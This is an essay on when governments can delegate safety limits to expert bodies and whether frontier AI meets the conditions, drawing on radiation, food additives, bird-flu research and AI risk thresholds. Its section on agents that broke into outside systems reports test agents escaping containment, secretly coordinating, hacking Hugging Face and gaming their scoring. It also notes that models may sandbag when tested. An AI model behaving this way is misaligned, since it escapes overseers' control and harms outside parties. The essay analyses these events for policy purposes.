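# When delegating safety limits to experts works, and whether frontier AI meets the conditions

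## What does it mean to let experts draw the line, and what counts as success?

Governments often let experts set safety limits. For example, a committee of scientists proposes how much of a chemical food may contain, or how large a radiation dose a worker may receive, and ministers write the figure into law, sometimes with changes. A line is a stated limit or trigger that separates acceptable conduct from conduct that is forbidden or needs extra safeguards. An expert body is a standing group whose members are chosen for their technical knowledge and do not represent voters or states. Delegated line-setting is any arrangement in which one or more governments let an expert body draw or propose lines.

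Experts have helped set safety limits for radiation, food additives, ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear exports. Limits for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have come mostly from the companies that build the models. Several proposals made in 2026 would give an expert body some of the work of setting these limits. Whether this is a good idea depends a lot on why delegation worked in other fields, when it did.

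### Three tasks behind one number

The European Union and the United States both limit arsenic in drinking water to 10 micrograms per litre. Setting that limit involved three tasks. Toxicologists estimated the hazard, meaning how many extra cancers a population would suffer at each concentration. Regulators chose how much of that risk to tolerate. They then translated the choice into an endpoint, a quantity that a water company can measure at the tap, which required an assumption about how much water people drink over a lifetime. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency considered 3 micrograms feasible but settled on 10, because it judged that the health gains from going lower did not justify the cost, a question that toxicological evidence alone could not settle.

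Regulators differ enormously in how much risk they accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gathers examples from aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators call acceptable ranges from one in a million (a British limit for transporting dangerous substances) to one in 100 billion (a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels). Some of the gap reflects differences between the activities rather than in values, but regulators didn't arrive at either figure by measurement.

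A formula can contain a value judgement too. The Dutch nuclear regulator limits the yearly probability of an accident with $10 \times N$ deaths to $10^{-5}/N^2$. The limit is one in 100,000 for 10 deaths and one in 10 million for 100 deaths. A regulator who cared only about expected deaths would have divided by $N$. Dividing by $N^2$ makes the limit 100 times lower when the deaths are 10 times higher, which treats one large disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same total toll.

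Translating a general safety limit into specific rules can change who passes, even though it looks like clerical work. American regulators of rocket launches used to apply separate limits of 30 in a million to the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with a toxic risk of 80 in a million and no other risk would have failed under the old rule and passes under the new one.

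### Questions that science cannot settle

Setting a safety limit rarely divides cleanly into estimates made by experts and choices made by politicians. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg explained why in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). He used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer.

Weinberg's main example was the genetic effect of very low radiation doses. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, then 150 millirem, close to the yearly dose that standard-setters of the time accepted for the public, raises the rate by half a per cent. Testing that prediction directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, or 195 million at 60 per cent. The estimate therefore depends on assuming that the effect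 is proportional to dose. Weinberg noted that indirect experiments pointed to a curve instead of a straight line, though these too extrapolated from high doses. An expert who recommends a limit in this range has to act on an assumption that nobody can check, and has to decide how cautious to be.

Rare accidents raise the same difficulty. Engineers of the period combined the failure rates of components to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in 10 million per reactor per year. They had no proof that they had thought of every way a reactor could fail. Testing the estimate directly would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even then the estimated rate implies only one accident on average.

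Weinberg divided the American dispute over supersonic airliners along these lines. He took it as settled science that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. Whether the aircraft's exhaust would thin the ozone layer was partly a scientific question and partly one that science could not answer at the time. Whether to build the aircraft was a question of values that had to be decided through politics. He thought the expert's special duty was to say where the science stops, and he observed that experts dislike doing so. In the dispute over low-dose radiation, for example, neither side was quite willing to say that the question could not be resolved.

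A reply in the same journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had conflated questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The objection matters for any committee that sets limits, because more research will improve its estimates of many hazards but cannot determine how many deaths are acceptable.

### A ladder of authority

Some legal scholars count an arrangement as delegation to an international body only if the body can make binding rules. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, include any case in which two or more states authorise an international body to decide or act, even if it can only give non-binding advice. They treat bindingness as a matter of degree. This wider definition suits safety limits because many influential expert bodies have no formal power, and it extends easily to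 bodies that serve a single government.

Experts have the least power when they only give advice. The World Health Organization encourages its member states to adopt the exposure limits for radio waves and magnetic fields set by a scientific body, the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), but states may ignore them. Experts have more power when the government must respond to their advice. Britain's Climate Change Committee recommends national carbon budgets, and a government that sets a different level has to publish its reasons. Their power is greater still when their decision stands unless someone overrules it. The US Sentencing Commission sends Congress its changes to the federal sentencing guidelines, and they take effect after about six months unless Congress legislates against them. Experts have the most power when their decision is binding. In the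 American system that Weinberg described, nobody could build a nuclear reactor until a licensing board had found "reasonable assurance" that the public would be safe.

A body's formal power is a poor guide to its influence. ICNIRP has no formal power over anyone, yet in 2004 the European Union wrote limits derived from its guidelines into a directive on workers' exposure. Radiologists objected that the limits would hamper magnetic resonance imaging, and the Union postponed the directive in 2008 and again in 2012. *Science, Politics and Transnational Regulation* (Ayal, Hareuveny and Perez, 2013) describes such bodies as having hybrid authority, both scientific and political, with a standing tension between the two. Regulators need someone to declare a scientific question closed, but science has no central office that can do so. To manage this tension, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate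 Change has governments approve the summaries of its reports by consensus, but by custom they can't change a summary without the consent of the relevant chapter's lead authors.

In *The hybrid legal-scientific dynamic of transnational scientific institutions*, Perez (2015) traces hybrid legal-scientific bodies to the public's demand for scientific certainty and the scarcity of law-making power between states. His three case studies are the climate panel, ICNIRP and the European Committee of Homeopaths. Evidently, a body can be organised like an expert authority without sound science behind it.

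### Why governments delegate

Governments delegate to experts for two main reasons, which *Epistemic communities and two goals of delegation* (Dunlop, 2010) calls efficiency and credibility. A government delegates for efficiency when it knows less than the experts do and wants advice that helps it reach its own aims. It delegates for credibility when it wants people to believe that it will keep a commitment. A safety limit costs money now and brings its benefits later, so everyone knows that ministers will be tempted to relax it. Handing the decision to people whom ministers do not control makes the promise to keep the limit easier to believe. The standard example is the independent central bank, which keeps control of interest rates away from politicians facing an election.

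These aims call for different degrees of control. A government that wants useful advice should choose the experts, set the questions and fix the timetable. According to the usual theory, if it wants to be believed, it should let the experts work independently, because an expert who only follows instructions makes a minister's claims no more credible.

Dunlop tested this on the European Commission's long effort to ban growth hormones in beef. In 1982 the Commission's agriculture department, which already favoured a ban, asked a committee of eminent veterinary scientists under Eric Lamming to assess five hormones. The committee chose its own question and worked at its own pace. Consumer groups and the European Parliament were worried about long-term effects and about farmers overdosing their animals, but the committee studied neither. It found all five hormones safe. By then the Commission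 had moved to ban them, and it cancelled the committee's final meeting and never published the report. Sixteen of the 22 members published it under their own names, in breach of a confidentiality agreement.

After the United States and Canada won a trade case against the ban, the Commission tried again. Its consumer-protection department had about 15 months to produce new assessments. It recruited a new group from several disciplines, vetted the members and wrote the mandate. The group concluded in 1999 that all six hormones now under review posed unacceptable risks, relying partly on evidence of misuse and failed export controls.

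The closely managed group was more efficient, as the theory predicts, but the prediction about credibility failed. The independent committee won little public confidence, while the managed group won a good deal, because its values matched those of the European public. Dunlop cautions that this was one highly politicised case, and that independence may matter more where the stakes are lower. Meyer (2013), in *Epistemic Institutions and Epistemic Cooperation in International Environmental Governance*, also doubts the conventional case for autonomous scientific advisers. He compares a regulator that needs advice to a firm deciding whether to make a component or buy it.

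There are two reasons to be cautious about copying the second committee. First, efficiency in Dunlop's sense means that the advice served the government's preferences, not that it was right. Second, credibility depends on the audience. The new assessment satisfied Europeans, but the international scientific consensus stayed roughly where Lamming's committee had left it. A safety limit meant to apply across rival states would have to convince people with different values.

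### Four tests of success

The hormone case also shows why "it worked" needs a definition. Letting experts draw the line succeeds to the extent that governments adopt the line, the regulated firms or states obey it, the experts revise it when the evidence changes, and the line reduces harm.

A line can pass some of these tests and fail others. Lamming's committee failed at adoption, regardless of the quality of its science. The 1999 assessment passed that test easily, and European experts upheld its position in reviews in 2000, 2002 and 2007. It is much harder to say whether it prevented any illness. The European limits on magnetic fields became law but met problems before employers had to comply.

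Reduced harm is the most important test and the hardest to apply, because it requires a guess at what would have happened without the line. For common injuries, a regulator can compare the figures before and after. For rare catastrophes, a decade without one proves little, for the reason Weinberg gave about reactors, so anyone judging the line has to rely on the other tests and on whether it addresses a plausible route to harm.

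### The lines that exist for AI

Legislators set compute thresholds, which are limits stated as the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, and the developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. Computation is easy to measure and to forecast before training starts, but it is a crude proxy for danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

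A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice towards a biological weapon, at which specified safeguards become necessary. Companies set these thresholds in their own published safety frameworks. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish their thresholds but lets them choose the thresholds themselves.

A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. An example could be that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a successful biological attack in a given year by more than some fraction of a percentage point. In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no company with a clear limit of this kind, and regulators had only begun to discuss the idea. People also discuss red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

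These map fairly well onto the three tasks. A risk threshold records how much risk is acceptable, and a capability threshold translates that choice into something testable. A company that sets a capability threshold without a risk threshold has still implicitly decided how much risk to accept. In the process Koessler and colleagues propose, the company first states how much risk it will tolerate. It then builds a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, by which steps, and how AI changes the odds at each step. Finally, it sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit without safeguards. Day-to-day decisions rely mainly on the capability threshold, because testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how many people it might kill.

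One argument for the procedure is consistency. If a company measures the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can see whether it is stricter about one than the other. Another is that fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But the estimates are poor, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. A numerical limit also rewards whoever produces a low estimate. The baseline is also disputable. If each company measures the risk its model adds to a world that already contains its rivals' models, they can all call their own contributions small.

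For these reasons Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company whose estimates showed that a capability threshold was too loose could still keep it if the benefits were large or the estimates looked unreliable. This is reasonable given the state of the estimates, but it leaves a lot of discretion with the company, which profits from release. Koessler and colleagues accept that companies should start setting risk thresholds, but they think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so, since the harm would fall on people outside the company.

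Experts from AI companies, government and the nuclear and aviation industries discussed similar questions at the AI Action Summit in 2025. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants agreed that setting any threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, and that a precise probability can hide this value judgement. Several found it hard to translate levels of risk reliably into levels of capability. Some doubted that AI could have limits like those of aviation, because it is new and general-purpose, while others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds.

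Explanations of why experts have set safety limits successfully in other fields tend to cite the same few conditions: settled science about the harm, an endpoint that inspectors can measure, a small number of regulated firms, and governments willing to adopt and enforce the limits. AI adds speed as a condition, because a committee that took five years to revise its limits would be setting them for models no longer in use. Some expert bodies, however, may have created the measurements and political consent that later observers took for preconditions.

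## How settled must the science of the harm be?

Settled science usually comes first in lists of the conditions for delegating safety limits to experts, but experts set the first international radiation limit in 1934 without it. They were trying to prevent burns and blood disorders, and they did not know how often lower doses cause cancer, which is the main concern behind today's limits. Physicists can now measure doses accurately, and epidemiologists have followed exposed people for decades, but little of this knowledge was available in 1934.

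### The first radiation limit

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and within months people who worked with them were reporting burns, hair loss and sore eyes. Over the next 30 years some radiologists lost fingers, and others died of anaemia or of skin cancers that grew out of old burns. People could see from these injuries that heavy exposure was dangerous, without needing a theory of radiation damage.

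At first, doctors measured radiation exposure in "erythema doses", one dose being the amount that turned skin red. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller estimated how much radiation operators received in several well-run American X-ray rooms, where the staff seemed healthy. He proposed that a worker could safely receive a hundredth of an erythema dose every 30 days. Three years later an international congress of radiologists in Stockholm adopted a physical unit, the roentgen, which measures how strongly X-rays ionise air. The congress also set up the protection committee that later became the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP).

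In 1934 the committee announced that a person in normal health could tolerate about 0.2 roentgens of X-rays a day. It called this a "tolerance dose", which implied that the body could cope with smaller amounts indefinitely. An American committee looked at much the same evidence and chose 0.1.

Scientists already had reasons to doubt that any dose was harmless. In 1927 the geneticist Hermann Muller had shown that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and later experiments found that the number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose. In the 1940s researchers noticed that American radiologists died of leukaemia far more often than other doctors. By the early 1950s doctors were finding extra leukaemia among survivors of the atomic bombs. In its 1954 recommendations the commission accepted that no dose above natural background could count as absolutely safe. It now chose an acceptable risk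 instead of looking for a harmless dose, and the limit for workers kept falling.

| Year | ICRP limit for workers | Rough equivalent per year | Main evidence or concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 0.2 roentgens a day | 500 millisieverts | Burns and blood disorders |
| 1950 | 0.3 roentgens a week | 150 millisieverts | Genetic damage, and many more exposed workers after the war |
| 1958 | 5 rem a year on average | 50 millisieverts | Genetic damage and leukaemia |
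| 1990 | 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years | 20 millisieverts | Longer follow-up of bomb survivors and better estimates of their doses |

By this reckoning, the first limit was about 25 times as high as the present one. The 1990 reduction came after new data raised the estimated risk of fatal cancer three- or fourfold. The commission still assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose at low levels. It can't verify this directly because the effect is too small to detect without an enormous sample, which is also why Weinberg's mouse experiment would have needed billions of mice.

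The 1934 committee knew that radiation caused the injuries and that less exposure was safer, and it could measure exposure, though it did not understand the hazard well. Because less exposure was known to be safer, the commission could correct the limit by lowering it when evidence about cancer arrived, without starting again.

Starting early with a poor number still left radiologists at risk. Amy Berrington and colleagues studied a century of deaths among British radiologists and found that those who joined the profession before 1921 died of cancer about 75 per cent more often than other male doctors, while those who joined after 1954 showed no excess. Radiologists who started in between, many of them in the era of the tolerance dose, probably suffered extra cancers decades later. Equipment was improving throughout, so the limits don't explain all of the decline.

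### Two votes on bird flu

In 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research that could be misused, faced a hazard that nobody could measure in this way. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose flu infections resemble human ones. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the journals asked the board whether to publish them.

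In December the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full and wanted the authors to remove the details that someone would need to repeat the experiments. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits for vaccines, treatments and bird monitoring did not justify the risk of deliberate misuse. The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need should still get the details, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. In January 2012 the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that the pause lasted a year.

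On 30 March 2012, after reading revised versions of both papers, the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, as reported in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The US health secretary agreed in April.

The board gave several reasons, according to the veterinary news site dvm360. The revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance of the virus. Preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information freely. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* notes that the board did not elaborate on the new evidence when it announced the vote. Fouchier's results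 also looked less frightening than the early publicity had suggested, since none of the ferrets that caught his altered virus through the air died of it.

Meanwhile, American export controls had ruled out the compromise of redacting the papers and sharing the details privately with the scientists who needed them. CTV News reported that, according to one member, the board would have preferred to stick with redaction. So the board reversed its position partly for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the papers were.

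The board could reasonably change its mind, because the manuscripts had changed and experts should respond to new evidence. But the members had no way to estimate how many people wanted to start a pandemic, or how much the papers would help them. The benefits to surveillance were also uncertain. Six of the eighteen experts who considered Fouchier's revised paper voted against it.

The 1934 radiation committees disagreed by a factor of two on the dose limit, but they agreed that a lower dose was safer. The flu experts did not even agree on whether publishing would make people safer, since it might help an attacker or might help health officials catch a natural pandemic early. The board did well by some of the tests of success, because the government took its advice and the board revised that advice within four months. But its votes decided only what happened to two papers, and gave virologists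 little idea of how it would judge the next one.

### Cyberattacks

Scientists understand some frontier AI risks much better than others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) fairly describes the field as a whole as lacking "stable scientific consensus", which it attributes to the pace of technological change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive a common minimum threshold for each of the three risks that the main AI companies track. It calls these thresholds floors, because any company could set a stricter one. It reaches a different kind of answer for each risk.

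For cyberattacks they start from expected harm. For each type of attack,

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ is the average damage from a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it.

One example is ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals break into a network and demand payment. The paper assumes that there would be 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add 10 per cent, or 5,000 attempts. Mythos Preview completed a simulated takeover of a corporate network in six of ten tries in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, so the paper sets $P$ at 0.6. With $4 million of damage per successful attack, the extra harm is $5{,}000 \times 0.6 \times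 \$4\text{ million} = \$12\text{ billion}$ a year.

Nine other types of attack bring the total to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model over the internet. The paper compares this with $1 billion, the figure in California's definition of a catastrophe.

Very little of this comes from observation. An outside estimate puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the number of attempts, success rates and damages for the ten types of attack so that the total cost would come to $500 billion. They also estimated the success rate for network takeovers a second way, by multiplying the chances of getting through each step of an attack. This gave 0.084 instead of 0.6, and they acknowledge that they have not resolved the difference. Using 0.084 in the ransomware example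 cuts the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

Correcting other errors could raise the total. The calculation includes only new attempts. If the criminals behind the original 50,000 attempts also used the model, and their success rate rose from the assumed 50 per cent to 60 per cent, that alone would add $20 billion.

The estimate does not count defenders' use of the same models to find and fix weaknesses. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from phishing, fraud and common malware, where defensive AI is most mature, according to the paper. If defenders offset all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, still far above $1 billion. However, the calculation hardly distinguishes dangerous models from weaker ones. On the paper's assumptions, a model that never completes the network takeover still causes about $50 billion of extra harm. A $1 billion limit would therefore have applied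 well before models reached the ability that the paper proposes as a trigger.

Their floor would require extra safeguards once a model could complete the simulated takeover at all, and it sensibly does not depend on the dollar figures. They argue that a change from never completing the exercise to sometimes completing it is harder to dispute than a limit of, say, 5 per cent. The exercise has 32 steps, and the testers would fix the software set-up and the amount of text that the model may process. No model released before 2026 had completed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten tries and Mythos Preview in six.

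Their rule for handling chance needs work. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to stop a single lucky run from deciding the matter. But with the type of interval they chose, one success always puts the lower end above zero.

The floor is a bit like the erythema dose. A completed takeover in a test is a crude sign that the model can do something dangerous, and people can agree on the sign without agreeing on the size of the harm. Without a common threshold, companies can react differently to similar abilities. OpenAI added safeguards when GPT-5.5 crossed the company's own cyber threshold in April 2026. Mythos Preview did better on the same exercise, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold.

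The science is weaker on how much the safeguards achieve. The authors calculate that a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release would give them to bring the estimate below $1 billion. They can't say whether any existing system of identity checks and monitoring does this. Their figures for different kinds of release are guesses, and they offer the 1.5 per cent as a target for auditors.

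### Biological weapons

The same formula produces no usable number for biological weapons. Researchers can check an estimate for cybercrime against past incidents, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in the modern era that nobody can observe how many are attempted, how often they succeed or how many people they usually kill.

Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into stages, from planning and obtaining materials to releasing the agent and avoiding detection. An attacker has to get through all of them, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and the later stages together succeed once in 1,000 times. The overall chance is then one in 2,000, and a model that made the planning perfect would raise it only to one in 1,000.

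This is reassuring as long as the practical stages stay difficult, but the authors think biological design software and laboratory automation are making them easier. Simple multiplication can also understate the risk when an attacker has several ways to complete a stage. If two independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19 per cent.

The available tests best measure AI's contribution at the stages where knowing it matters least. Models score near the maximum on written questions about planning. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the best models score about 52 per cent and human experts about 22 per cent. Researchers have no agreed test of how much AI helps someone produce a usable weapon or deliver it.

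Anthropic has also run trials in which people write plans with and without its models. Claude Opus 4 raised their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Evaluators then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. A model may also perform below its ability when it detects a test.

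The paper therefore describes what a biological floor would look like but does not set one. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each practical stage of an attack, with ranges for their uncertainty, and simulations would combine the estimates. The floor would apply if the overall chance of a successful attack rose by more than a fixed factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of the simulations. Nobody has yet collected the estimates, and the paper acknowledges that researchers could not check them against real attacks even if they had them.

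Laboratory trials can supply some of the missing evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff assessed the work without knowing which group it came from.

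Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. People with models did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

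So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial is good evidence that a high score on a biology test doesn't prove a model can enable novices to do a virologist's work. It can't show how much the models of 2026 would help, because the newest models it included were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which became available partway through. GPT-5 scored about 41 per cent on the virology test and GPT-5.5 about 52 per cent, but nobody knows what the extra 11 points mean for success in the lab.

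The participants also had both disadvantages and advantages compared with a determined attacker. They had only four hours of training in using AI models, and some hardly used them. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not ask anyone to carry out a whole project from start to finish. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

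### Automated AI research

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. This could cause harm indirectly, by speeding up progress so much that people have less time to understand new models and prepare defences against their misuse. Anterola and colleagues considered it infeasible to estimate the expected harm of something unprecedented, so they set a threshold for the speed of progress instead.

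They looked for the least demanding standard that the companies had already published. OpenAI's threshold is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". Anthropic's is twice the normal rate of progress. If "several months" means three and Anthropic's doubling lasts a year, both thresholds imply 12 months of extra progress. Five times the normal rate produces 15 months' worth of progress in three months, and twice the normal rate produces 24 months' worth in 12. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is vague enough to fit either.

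The proposed floor is therefore progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Progress is measured by an index that combines scores from many tests. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 about 134 days later, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Earlier Claude models had gained about 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast as before, well short of five times.

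Anyone with the scores can check this calculation, though the baseline in the example comes from just two models. The number five is harder to defend, because it comes from wording that the companies chose for themselves, and nobody has shown that progress at four times the trend would be safe. The measure also lags, since a model appears in the index only after the speed-up that produced it. The index also doesn't show whether AI caused the speed-up or the company simply bought more computers. The paper argues that a sudden acceleration deserves extra caution whatever its cause, which seems right if the worry is having time to prepare.

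### Agents that broke into outside systems

People could also lose control of AI systems that act on their own. Until 2026, most evidence of this risk came from controlled tests. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions) escaped an internal OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. Marcus explained at the time, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, that the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face, apparently in search of answers to the test. The research group METR later estimated that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Its investigators concluded that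 the agents had cooperated to try to manipulate the test's scoring system. They also acknowledged gaps in the evidence, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The records were enormous and incomplete, and the investigators had used other AI agents to help read them.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called the incident a "wake-up call". The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'* reported that he expected more such incidents and said controlled tests had shown for months that agents would cheat and deceive to reach unintended goals. In October he and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to oversee containment standards. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that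 they also wanted developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first.

Yann LeCun, who shared the same award, did not sign. He told Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents' test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". Higgins (2026, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*) similarly argues that OpenAI had not restricted its agents properly and that many commentators accepted the industry's dramatic account too quickly.

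The two camps partly agree, since the scientists also blamed weak testing and containment in their letter. They disagree about whether better engineering will keep working as models improve. If LeCun is right, competent security staff could have prevented the break-in and can prevent the next one, whereas if Bengio is right, more capable agents will keep looking for ways around whatever barriers people build.

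The Hugging Face incident doesn't show which of these views is right, because a badly built test environment and an agent prone to cheating would both help explain it. Researchers could get better evidence by counting how often agents try to get out of well-built environments, and seeing whether the rate rises or falls as models improve.

LeCun goes too far when he says that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". OpenAI had set them a hacking test, but in its own report it described their communications with each other as unauthorised. Marcus is more careful. He says that the agents were cheating on a test and had no grand goal of their own, but he still expects more such break-ins because nobody has built reliable guardrails.

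Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objects to calling the agents reckless. In her view, the incident is evidence about OpenAI's testing and containment, and talk of what the software "wants" shifts blame away from the company. She therefore favours compulsory testing, incident reporting and liability for foreseeable harm. So someone who thinks the incident was purely an engineering failure can still want outside experts to set engineering standards.

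People agree much less about how bad a loss of control could become. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero". Exame notes that this is his personal judgement, not a finding from an investigation. Much higher estimates are also personal judgements.

### What experts could justify now

The science of cyberattacks is settled enough to set an initial limit. There have been many incidents with real victims, and researchers can repeat the tests. As with the flu papers, greater ability can help defenders as well as attackers, so a ban on capable models would be hard to justify from the evidence. A trigger for extra safeguards is easier to defend, because setting it wrongly would do less harm and the experts can adjust it.

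The case for a precise biological line is weak because experts can't yet say how much a given model raises the chance of a successful attack. They agree that such an attack could be catastrophic, so they can still justify a precautionary line if they are honest about its basis. OpenAI took this approach when it applied its stricter safeguards to GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, and Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4.

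For automated AI research, experts can justify an alarm that prompts closer inspection, but they can't call five times the trend a safe speed, because nobody has established how speed translates into harm.

Loss of control is the least settled of the four, and a limit based on the probability of catastrophe would be unsound. Containment is a more promising basis for a limit, because Bengio and LeCun both think that the barriers failed, even though they disagree about what the agents' behaviour means for the future. A committee could write rules for stronger barriers without resolving that disagreement.

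## Can the thing being limited be measured?

A committee that writes rules for frontier AI, whether about containment or dangerous abilities, needs a way to tell when a company has broken them. That depends on the endpoint, which is the measured quantity the committee sets a limit on. A good endpoint has four properties: outsiders can check it without taking the company's word, repeated tests give roughly the same result, a worse reading means more danger, and the company can't easily improve the reading without reducing the danger.

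The concentration of arsenic in drinking water has all four properties, more or less. Any competent laboratory can test a sample, and a second laboratory will get a similar result. More arsenic causes more cancer. A water company could cheat by choosing which taps to sample, but an inspector can choose different ones.

### From rats to a daily limit

Toxicologists who set limits for food additives use animal experiments, because they can't feed people increasing doses until someone falls ill. From the results they calculate an acceptable daily intake, the amount that a person can consume every day for a lifetime without "appreciable risk".

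*Acceptable daily intakes for agricultural and veterinary chemicals* (2024), published by Australia's pesticide regulator, the APVMA, describes the usual experiment. Researchers give three groups of animals different doses and leave a fourth group unexposed. They choose the doses so that the highest causes obvious poisoning and the lowest should cause none. They look for the highest dose that causes no detectable harm, called the "no-observed-adverse-effect level". Toxicologists take this dose from the most sensitive species and divide it by a safety factor, usually 100.

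Benzoic acid, a common preservative in soft drinks, is a simple example. The European Commission's advisers settled on a no-effect dose of 500 mg per kilogram of body weight per day in the Scientific Committee on Food's *Opinion on Benzoic acid and its salts* (2002). The acceptable daily intake is therefore

$$\frac{500 \text{ mg/kg}}{100} = 5 \text{ mg/kg}$$

or 300 mg a day for an adult who weighs 60 kg. Regulators then set a maximum concentration for each type of food. The European Union allows 150 mg per litre in most flavoured soft drinks, so this adult would reach the daily limit by drinking two litres. Inspectors don't have to follow anyone around to see how much they drink, because they can test the drink.

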